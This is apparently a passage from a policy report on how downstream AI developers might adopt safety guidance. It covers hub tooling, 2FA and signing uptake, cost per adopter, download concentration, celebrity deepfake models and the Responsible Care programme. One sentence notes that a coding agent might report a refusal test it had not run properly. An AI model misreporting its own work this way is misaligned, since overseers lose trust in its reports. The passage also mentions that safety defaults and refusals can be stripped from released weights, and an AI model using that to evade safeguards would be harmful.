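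Hubs can also pass documentation from a parent model to the models built on it. The licence, the usage policy and what is known about the original training data don't change when somebody fine-tunes a model, so a hub could copy them into the new model's card automatically. It should leave out the parent's safety scores or label them clearly as the parent's. If someone finds a serious fault in a parent model, the hub could also use the links between models to alert the owners of every model built on it.

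### When platforms require a tool

The history of two-factor login suggests that developers may not use a tool even when it is free and convenient. Two-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Like a refusal test, it takes developers some effort and mostly protects other people, because somebody who steals a developer's account can insert malicious code into software that many others use.

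In May 2022, 16.5 per cent of active GitHub users had some form of two-factor login, as did 6.44 per cent of users of npm, GitHub's registry of JavaScript packages, according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer*. GitHub announced that everyone who contributed code would need two-factor login by the end of 2023. It had already begun requiring it from the maintainers of npm's most important packages (GitHub, *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA*, 2022).

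GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95 per cent of the code contributors who were required to use 2FA in 2023 complied. Adoption among all active contributors, including people who only comment, rose by 54 per cent. The 16.5 and 95 per cent figures describe different populations, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of the rule. GitHub also started with the people whose accounts could do the most harm if stolen, and they may have been more willing than average to comply. Still, it is hard to believe that most of them would have turned on 2FA that year without being told to.

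PyPI, the Python registry, took longer. It began offering two-factor login in 2019, announced in May 2023 that all users would need it by the end of the year, and required it of new users from that August, according to PyPI's *2FA Enforcement for New User Registrations* (2023). Fiedler (2024), in *2FA Required for PyPI*, describes how PyPI encouraged people to switch before two-factor login became mandatory for all users in January 2024. In 2022, it offered 4,000 free security keys to maintainers of the most downloaded projects. It later publicised the coming rule through blog posts and podcasts, and emailed people who uploaded without two-factor login turned on.

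Research on software signing compares optional and required tools more cleanly. Developers sign software by attaching a cryptographic proof of who published it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared Maven Central, a Java registry that requires signatures, with PyPI, Hugging Face and Docker Hub, which did not. Docker Hub, which hosts packaged applications, had its own signing tool.

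| Practice and platform | Rule | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login, npm, May 2022 | Optional for most | 6.44% of users |
| Two-factor login, GitHub, May 2022 | Optional | 16.5% of active users |
| Two-factor login, GitHub, 2023–24 | Required | Nearly 95% of contributors told to use it |
| Signing, Hugging Face, 2023 | Optional | 0.1% of changes to models |
| Signing, PyPI, 2023 | Optional, then withdrawn in May | 0.2% of files |
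| Signing, Docker Hub, 2023 | Optional, with its own tool | 1.0% of versions |
| Signing, Maven Central, 2023 | Required | 97.1% of files |

The requirement did not guarantee that developers signed properly. Only 72.9 per cent of Maven Central's signatures in 2023 were valid, so about 71 per cent of its files had a valid signature. On Docker Hub, where the tool handled most of the process, every signature was valid. Schorlemmer and colleagues concluded that a registry's policy mainly affects how many developers sign, while good tools affect how well they sign. The four registries serve different communities, so other differences between them may explain part of these results.

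In the same study, neither new government and industry standards that recommended signing nor news of major attacks had a visible effect within six months. But maintainers who had signed once tended to continue. One-time help with a developer's first refusal comparison could therefore have a lasting effect.

Optional tools can be more widely used than Docker Hub's. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 20 per cent of uploads in the past year used trusted publishing, an optional and safer way to upload. Seventeen per cent of uploads included an attestation, a verifiable record of where the software came from. PyPI's standard upload workflow on GitHub produces attestations by default, which probably explains why so many developers who use trusted publishing also provide them.

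A platform's requirement to use a tool resembles a buyer's demand, since a developer who refuses cannot publish there. It is not strictly support, because it does not reduce the developer's work. But good support makes a requirement easier to accept. GitHub redesigned the set-up process for two-factor login before the rollout, and related requests for help fell by a third even as more people used it. Platforms still have some continuing work. PyPI's staff dealt with 2,221 account recoveries in 2025, and phishing attacks on its users continued.

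### Cost per adopter

No published figures compare the cost of these approaches for AI developers. The table uses invented costs for 100,000 developers who do not yet run the refusal comparison. Its rates of use come from the evidence above where possible.

In the estimate for advice, recruiting and assessing each firm costs £500, and the average voucher payment is £1,000. A third of firms use the voucher, as in the Growth Vouchers trial, and half of those start running the comparison. For emailed warnings, testing each model and writing to its owner costs £5, and 3.1 per cent of owners respond, as in the WordPress group with the best response. A tool on a hub costs £1 million a year plus £5 per model tested. If the tool is optional, 1 per cent of developers use it, as with signing on Docker Hub. If it runs by default, half of developers leave it on, though that figure is a guess.

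| Support | Yearly cost | New adopters | Cost per adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with a voucher | £83 million | 16,700 | £5,000 |
| Emailed warning | £0.5 million | 3,100 | £160 |
| Optional tool on the hub | £1 million | 1,000 | £1,000 |
| Tool that runs by default | £1.5 million | 50,000 | £30 |

The default tool costs so much less per adopter than advice that the exact numbers hardly matter. Even if only 300 of the 100,000 developers left the tool on, it would cost no more per adopter than advice. However, an optional tool that few people use is not very good value.

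The comparison understates the value of advice, because an adviser can help the three-person firm with complaints, human review and the safety of its medical answers, while the default tool runs a single test. Firms that adopt the tool have also done less than those that follow advice, since they have only allowed a test to run, and some will ignore the result.

The difference widens as the number of developers grows. If that number rises by 40 per cent in a year, the advice programme needs 40 per cent more money, and more advisers, to help the same share. The default tool would cost only £1.7 million, or £24 per adopter, because its fixed cost stays the same. It also reaches new developers when they start, so uptake can keep pace with growth.

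### What coding agents could do

Coding agents can already write policies, fill in registers and draft model cards. In the estimate for the three-person firm, four tasks took 32 of the 176 hours: reading the guidance and adapting a policy, checking the original model's documents, updating the model card, and running the refusal comparison. If an agent did all four, the firm would save about $2,900. If it also halved the time spent on security, medical tests and monitoring, the total saving would be 84 hours, worth about $7,700. The founder would still have to decide what risk to accept and who should review the answers.

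Written documentation is the easiest part of the guidance to automate. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, had a language model write model cards for 48 popular Hugging Face models from their files and research papers. About 54 per cent of the cards were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. The language model was worse at matching the original cards' caveats and recommendations, which call for judgment.

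These conditions were favourable because Toma and colleagues chose original models with long, detailed cards and excluded fine-tunes. The quality of the generated cards depended heavily on whether the model had a research paper, while technical files such as configurations added little. Few small developers write a paper about a fine-tune, so an agent working for them would usually have to rely on the training script and the parent model's card. These can show what the developer did, but not how the model's behaviour changed.

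Some tools try to fill such gaps. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) completes missing fields using information from the cards of similar models. This might work for technical details that the models share, but it could be harmful for safety information. Two models with the same parent can differ greatly in what they refuse, and a plausible sentence from another model's card would hide the fact that nobody had tested this one. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for generated cards, cites earlier work in which automatic generation made documentation more complete, though more complete documentation is not necessarily accurate.

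Coding agents could reduce risk more directly by running tests. An agent that has just fine-tuned a model can load the original, send the same harmful requests to both and report the difference. If it did so without being asked, the test would reach developers who had never heard of the guidance. The developer would still need to act on the result, and an agent might report a test that it had not run properly. A hub could guard against false reports by accepting scores only with a log of the model's answers, or by repeating a sample of the tests.

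Only a few companies would need to add a default test to reach many developers, and persuading them would be a much smaller task than persuading 100,000 developers to read a document. In June 2026, Claude Code and Codex accounted for 44 per cent of the agent users that Hugging Face counted, and for about two-thirds of those whose agent it could identify. These figures are rough because they cover only traffic through Hugging Face's Python library and count a person once for each agent used. They also vary a lot from month to month.

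### The limits of built-in help

A hub that introduces a strict rule may lose users, because developers can publish weights on another hub, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or on an ordinary website. This risk probably depends on how much work the rule requires. Few developers will leave a hub where their users and collaborators are over a ten-minute automatic test, but many might if they had to write a 20-page risk assessment. Hubs could reduce the risk by acting together. PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the language Ruby, introduced two-factor requirements around the same time as GitHub, which left developers with fewer places to avoid them.

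Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safety defaults. With Stable Diffusion, for example, switching off the safety checker takes a small change to the code. Defaults therefore do little to stop deliberate misuse, but they can still prevent accidents, because a developer who doesn't know about a problem has no reason to disable the test that would reveal it. Defaults lose even this benefit if they annoy people. The developer of a medical chatbot, for instance, will soon remove a filter that often blocks harmless questions about medicines.

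Williams and colleagues warn that upstream developers may also be too restrictive. Downstream developers sometimes modify a model specifically so that it refuses less. A security firm may need a model that will discuss how attacks work, and a poisons helpline may need one that will discuss lethal doses. An upstream developer worried about its own liability could block both. Showing the downstream developer the result and asking for an explanation would avoid most of this problem, though it would let some bad modifications through. Upstream developers could then reserve blocking for the few requests that no legitimate product needs to answer.

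A general tool also cannot show whether a model is safe for a specific use. The three-person firm's model might refuse every harmful request in a standard test and still tell a parent to give a child an adult dose. To catch that error, somebody has to know who uses the chatbot and have a clinician read its answers. Individual help is worth its higher price here. Governments could decide which firms to offer it to by looking at automatic test results and what each developer says its model is for.

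## How wide adoption must be to reduce risk

Guidance does not have to reach most developers if a few of them account for most of the risk. On Hugging Face, 1.5 per cent of models account for 99.2 per cent of downloads, so guidance that reached a few thousand developers could cover most of the use there. It would probably cover much less of the risk, because some harmful models have only a few hundred downloads each. Adoption must also make developers safer, which it doesn't always do. US chemical companies that joined a large voluntary programme in the 1990s cut their pollution no faster than other firms.

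### Developers, use and risk

Uptake gives every developer equal weight, so the three-person firm with the medical chatbot counts as much as an account whose models have a hundred million downloads. An alternative measure could weight developers by how much people use their models, or by risk, which is roughly the amount of use multiplied by the expected harm per use.

The table uses invented numbers for 100 developers to show how far these measures can diverge.

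| Type of model | Developers | Uses a year | Incidents per million uses | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular general models | 2 | 9,000,000 | 1 | 9 |
| Specialist products, such as medical chatbots | 93 | 900,000 | 10 | 9 |
| Models made to cause harm | 5 | 100,000 | 120 | 12 |

The two developers of popular models account for 90 per cent of use but only 30 per cent of incidents. The five malicious developers account for 40 per cent of incidents with 1 per cent of use.

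If adopters account for a share *s* of the risk, and adoption cuts the harm from their models by a proportion *e*, total risk falls by

*s* × *e*.

Suppose that following the guidance halves a developer's incidents. If only the two popular developers follow it, total risk falls by 15 per cent. If the 93 specialists follow it too, the total reduction is 30 per cent. Even perfect guidance could not cut risk by more than 60 per cent, because the malicious developers would ignore it.

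Two adopters in a hundred reduce risk here, so the premise that risk falls only if adoption is wide is too strong. But a government that wanted a 25 per cent reduction would still need wide adoption. The adopters would have to account for half the risk, so the government would have to persuade the two popular developers and 62 of the 93 specialists.

### How concentrated downloads are

Downloads are the best public measure of how much people use open models. Longpre and colleagues collected the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Because the list changed from week to week, this gave them 2,875 models, which together had 49.6 per cent of all downloads but made up only about 0.15 per cent of the models on Hugging Face at the time. Hugging Face appears to have misdescribed this result in March 2026, when it reported that the 200 most downloaded models had 49.6 per cent of downloads.

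The 1.5 per cent figure comes from Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as covered in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. The hub has 2.96 million models, so 1.5 per cent is about 44,000.

Downloads are also concentrated in a few accounts and a few models. A community analysis on Hugging Face found that the 50 most downloaded accounts had about 80 per cent of all downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that, among the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026, the top 100 had 53.4 per cent of the group's downloads and the top 500 had 79.1 per cent.

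Public applications show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues found that only 2.24 per cent of models had a recorded link to any Space. Among the linked models, the top tenth, about 5,700, had 79.8 per cent of the links. These were not always the most downloaded models, so a government that used downloads alone to choose which developers to contact would miss some whose models the public uses through applications.

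### The case for a few thousand developers

Judging by these figures, the task looks much easier than persuading all of the roughly 100,000 developers estimated to publish fine-tuned models. The imaginary government programme that persuades 5,000 developers a year would reach 5 per cent of them in its first year if it chose them at random. If it started with the most downloaded accounts, it could cover nearly all downloads from the hub.

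Growth in the number of developers would also matter less, because thousands of newcomers with a few downloads each would lower the share of developers who follow the guidance but hardly change those developers' share of use. The group of most downloaded models is also fairly stable. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), none of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026.

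Some of the most downloaded accounts redistribute other people's models, so persuading one of them to follow the guidance could improve many models at once. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community received 16.4 per cent of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The account mostly publishes compressed copies that people can run on their own computers. If such an account checked whether each copy still refused harmful requests and published the results, people who downloaded the copies would benefit even if the original developers had never heard of the guidance.

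Small developers can be among the most important to reach, because one person with no compliance department could matter as much as a large company. When Longpre and colleagues excluded downloads of models more than a year old, the personal account Bingsu had 5.3 per cent of all downloads since 2020, more than Facebook's 4.6 per cent.

### What downloads leave out

A download count records how often people or programs retrieved a file. A hospital could download a model once and use it for thousands of patients, while an automated test could download another model every hour and never prompt it. Longpre and colleagues note that vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small Meta model during its own testing.

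The extreme concentration in the raw download figures may partly reflect old software that keeps fetching the same files. One analysis tried to correct for this by counting only downloads within a year of a model's creation and crediting downloads of modified models to the developer of the original. On that measure, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 per cent to over 50 per cent.

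Many of the most downloaded models are also irrelevant to guidance on modification. The most downloaded model in Friedman's snapshot, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns text into numbers so that a search engine can compare passages. It does not answer questions, so it has no refusals that modification could remove. The ten most downloaded of the newer models in Longpre and colleagues' data all appear to be originals, re-uploads, or copies compressed or converted to another format. None looks like a model that a downstream developer trained for a new purpose.

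It would be useful to know how concentrated downloads are among fine-tuned models that can answer questions or produce images, but none of these sources gives that figure. A government could calculate it from public data, at least for models whose developers name the model they fine-tuned.

The figures exclude products outside the hub. Hugging Face warned in its summer report that its data cover neither API use nor private deployments, according to The AI Wire. The three-person firm serves the patients of 20 clinics, but it never publishes its model, so its share of downloads is zero. A programme that started with the most downloaded accounts would never contact it. API providers could identify their largest customers, but a large customer may use a model only for low-risk work such as sorting invoices.

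Even a perfect measure of use would not show who causes the most harm. A medical chatbot with 500 users can do more damage than a spell checker with 5 million. In an extreme case, somebody could remove a capable model's safeguards, use it for one serious attack and never share it.

### Deepfake models as a test case

Models that make fake images of real people are a good test of whether focusing on popular models would work. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models on Civitai, a hub for image models, that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". Almost all of these were fine-tuned to produce realistic images of a particular person. Together, the tagged models had 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

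They also examined more than 2,000 deepfake variants of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Ninety-six per cent depicted women. They found no sign that the people depicted had consented, and many of the models' descriptions hinted at sexual use. Not all of these people were famous. One person whose likeness was available as a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

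The average "Celebrity" model had 433 downloads. Together, these models had about one-hundredth as many downloads as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had in the first seven months of 2026. A programme that ranked models by downloads would therefore put nearly every deepfake model far down its list. Yet a few hundred downloads could produce thousands of images of the person depicted.

Downloads of these models were also much more evenly spread than downloads on Hugging Face. The study's figures imply that the 100 most popular had 9.6 per cent of the downloads. If a government had persuaded the developers of those 100 to withdraw them, more than 34,000 models would have remained, with an average of 392 downloads each.

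Uploads were more concentrated than downloads. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, and one of them had uploaded 975. About half had uploaded just one, and the other half had uploaded 96 per cent of the models. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs could ban the most active uploaders and require evidence of consent. Few people would have to be dealt with, but that would take enforcement, because people who set out to make deepfakes are unlikely to stop when a government publishes advice.

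People can still make new models after a hub removes one. Creators needed as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a powerful graphics card. Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it, yet the researchers found almost 200 deepfake models there. Civitai's rules mainly restricted the sample images on a model's page, so a creator could post inoffensive samples and people who downloaded the model could still use it to make explicit images.

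Hawkins and colleagues relied on creators' tags and, for ethical reasons, did not run the models they studied, so they could not tell how many people used them to make sexual images. They also could not see models that people shared privately. Whatever the exact numbers, the main problem for a strategy based on downloads is that each of these models can seriously harm one person without ever becoming popular.

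### What guidance can do for different developers

What guidance can achieve depends on why a developer's models are unsafe. Some developers are willing and able to follow it, some are willing but unable, some are indifferent, and some are malicious.

Developers who are willing and able to follow guidance, such as the small industrial software company with its own AI governance officer, need only good information. Guidance may add little where they would have taken care anyway, but it can still help with dangers that are easy to miss. For example, training a model on harmless data can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

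Guidance cannot always give developers who are willing but unable what they lack. It could be enough for the imagined maker of the school app, who only needs to learn that the problem exists and how to test for it. The three-person firm also needs a clinician, and an API customer may need information from the upstream developer, though guidance can at least tell them what to ask for.

Indifferent developers won't look for advice, but they might run a ten-minute test if a customer required it or a tool automated it. Guidance therefore affects them mainly through other people. For example, a clinic can copy the test into a contract, and a hub can build it into its upload page.

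Malicious developers will not follow guidance, and some of it could help them. Williams and colleagues recommend that upstream developers explain which modifications are likely to increase risk, but someone could learn from these explanations how to remove the safeguards. Upstream developers can reduce this danger by publishing a test and its result without describing the most effective way to break the model.

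In practice, indifference and malice are hard to tell apart. Some creators of deepfake models asked users not to make explicit images but did nothing to prevent it. They may have thought of themselves as fans. Few can have been motivated by tips, which totaled about $1,500 across all the "Celebrity" models. Some might stop if a hub told them they needed consent, while others would move to a private forum.

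Nobody has measured how many developers belong to each group, or how much of the risk each group accounts for. Guidance with good tools could remove a lot of the risk if most of it comes from willing developers who don't know what to test. But if most of it comes from malicious developers, the guidance would achieve little even if everyone else adopted it.

### Responsible Care

Wide adoption is useful only if it changes how adopters behave. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a cautionary example because it was widely adopted and researchers could check what its members did.

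Nash points out that trade associations have tended to impose environmental codes in industries that the public distrusts. The public distrusted the US chemical industry after a series of accidents, the worst of which, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies had to adopt six codes with over 100 management practices and report their own progress every year.

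The codes covered companies' practices and let them set their own targets. One required a continuing reduction in waste, but a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. The reports did not need outside verification, and the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply. In Australia, Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) had already identified weaknesses in the programme and argued for a different approach to regulation.

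King and Lenox tested whether the US programme reduced pollution in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. Facilities that emitted more than this counted as dirtier than their peers. They combined the results for each firm and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

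Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler comparisons, they improved more slowly relative to other firms in the same branch. King and Lenox found no statistically significant difference between members and non-members in a stricter analysis that compared each firm with itself over time. Few firms joined or left during the period, so this analysis had little chance of detecting an effect in either direction. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

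The programme had the kind of reach that the argument for a few thousand developers relies on. In 1990, its 130 members were less than a tenth of the firms but owned about a third of the facilities, and the association's members produced most of the industry's output. In the formula, *s* was probably large, but *e* for toxic emissions was close to zero.

The study does not rule out benefits from Responsible Care. It did not measure accidents or how members dealt with their suppliers. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss part of its effect.

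### Selection effects

A selection effect is a difference between adopters and others that existed before adoption. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join Responsible Care, so comparing only members' and non-members' emissions at the end of the period would have made the programme look worse than it was.

The bias can also make a programme look better than it is, as it probably does in the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials. Nobody can predict which way the bias will go for AI guidance. Careful developers might adopt it because they already run tests, or careless ones because they want some protection after an incident.

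Suppose that models from developers who follow the guidance refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests, up from 88 per cent a year earlier, while other developers' models refuse 70 per cent, up from 60 per cent. The adopters gained only 2 points while the others gained 10, but comparing only the current figures would make the guidance appear to add 20 points.

Comparing changes solves part of the problem, but it can also mislead. King and Lenox found that firms with unusually high emissions one year tended to improve the next, partly because an accidental release seldom happens two years running. If developers adopt guidance just after a bad test result, their next result will probably be better whether or not the guidance helps. A randomised trial would avoid both problems.

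*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses several threats to voluntary programmes. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones (selection), members may do less than they promised because nobody checks, and firms outside can benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. All three could happen with AI guidance, especially if developers could advertise that they followed it without publishing a test.

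### What successful programmes have in common

Some voluntary programmes appear to work. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry set up to improve its own safety. They cite research by Rees that found the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they competed less with one another. A government regulator also backed it. Twice the institute gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

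King later wrote more generally, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance, and they give members a forum to revise the rules.

By 2002, the industry had replaced Responsible Care's original codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The 2000 study covers only the earlier version, so it cannot show whether these changes reduced pollution.

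Downstream AI developers are in a worse position than the chemical firms in most of these respects. There are far more of them, many belong to no association, and anyone can enter the market. Few have a regulator that could act on a bad result. A general code that told them to manage risk and report their own progress would probably do no better than Responsible Care.

But the results of AI guidance are easier to check than results in many other industries, at least for public models. King and Lenox could do their study only because US law made chemical plants report their emissions, and they thought similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. Anyone can download a public model and its parent and compare their refusals. Guidance could therefore recommend a measurable result, such as no significant loss of refusals, and a hub or researcher could check it without relying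 on the developer's word.

### Guidance alone, as a trial or with binding rules

People who agree on all this evidence can still disagree about what governments should do. Some may think guidance is enough, others may want to use it as a trial for later rules, and others may see it as a supplement to binding duties.

The best argument for guidance alone is that binding rules would burden very many developers to address harms that nobody has shown to be common. Most modified models are hardly used, and many could not hurt anyone. If the remaining risk is mainly accidental, cheap tests and warnings could remove much of it without requiring hobbyists to register with a regulator. Williams and colleagues accept that guidance could "prove sufficient without new regulatory obligations". Whether it would depends on malicious developers accounting for little of the risk, which the deepfake study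 gives some reason to doubt.

Treating guidance as a trial makes sense because nobody yet knows which tests predict real harm, or how much a model's refusal of harmful requests can weaken before the loss is too great. If a government made a poor test compulsory, every developer would have to run it, and the law might take years to correct. A voluntary version could reveal the problem with less wasted effort. Williams and colleagues add that trying out requirements first could make developers less likely to leave for countries with looser rules.

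However, the developers who volunteer for a trial are not the ones a law would have to compel. A test that works well for careful developers might be easy for indifferent ones to fake. A trial can also end up replacing a decision on binding rules. The chemical association's original purpose was to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it took years of emissions data to show that its programme was not speeding up improvement. A government could reduce this risk by deciding beforehand what it will measure, when the trial will end and what result would lead to binding rules.

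Guidance cannot stop a developer who intends harm. This is the argument for combining it with binding rules, which Williams and colleagues favour. Under the upstream rules they propose, the developer of a foundation model would have to consider how others might modify it, identify the changes likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level, and add safeguards where feasible. One upstream developer could reduce the risk from thousands of modified models, including those made by people who would never read guidance. This approach works best before the model's weights are public.

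Williams and colleagues also sketch a rule for a small subset of downstream developers. It would apply only if the original model was already regulated. A developer would be covered if it knowingly and significantly weakened the model's safeguards, or if there were other reasons to believe that its modification had created an unacceptable risk. Those reasons could include an explicit warning from the upstream developer, a large gain in ability at tasks used in high-risk fields, or a large amount of training compute. Covered developers would have to register and show either that their changes had not raised risk to an unacceptable level or that they had dealt with the danger.

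This rule's main attraction is that it would leave out nearly all small developers, but it could also leave out many deepfake models. Their creators usually add a person's likeness and may not change any safeguards, and the original image model may not be regulated. A law aimed at a model's purpose would suit these cases better. Williams and colleagues mention a UK bill that would make it a crime to optimise an AI model to create child sexual abuse material, regardless of how many people download it.

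The subset rule also wouldn't cover the maker of the school app, who didn't mean to weaken the safeguards and had no reason to think they had been weakened. Guidance and automatic tests would still be the main protection against such accidents. The rule and the guidance could also conflict. If only developers who know about lost refusals have a legal duty to register, small developers would have a reason to avoid the comparison that reveals them, even though it is the most important test for them to run under the guidance. Regulators could prevent this by exempting anyone who repairs the model before releasing it, or by having the hub run the test so that developers can't avoid learning the result.
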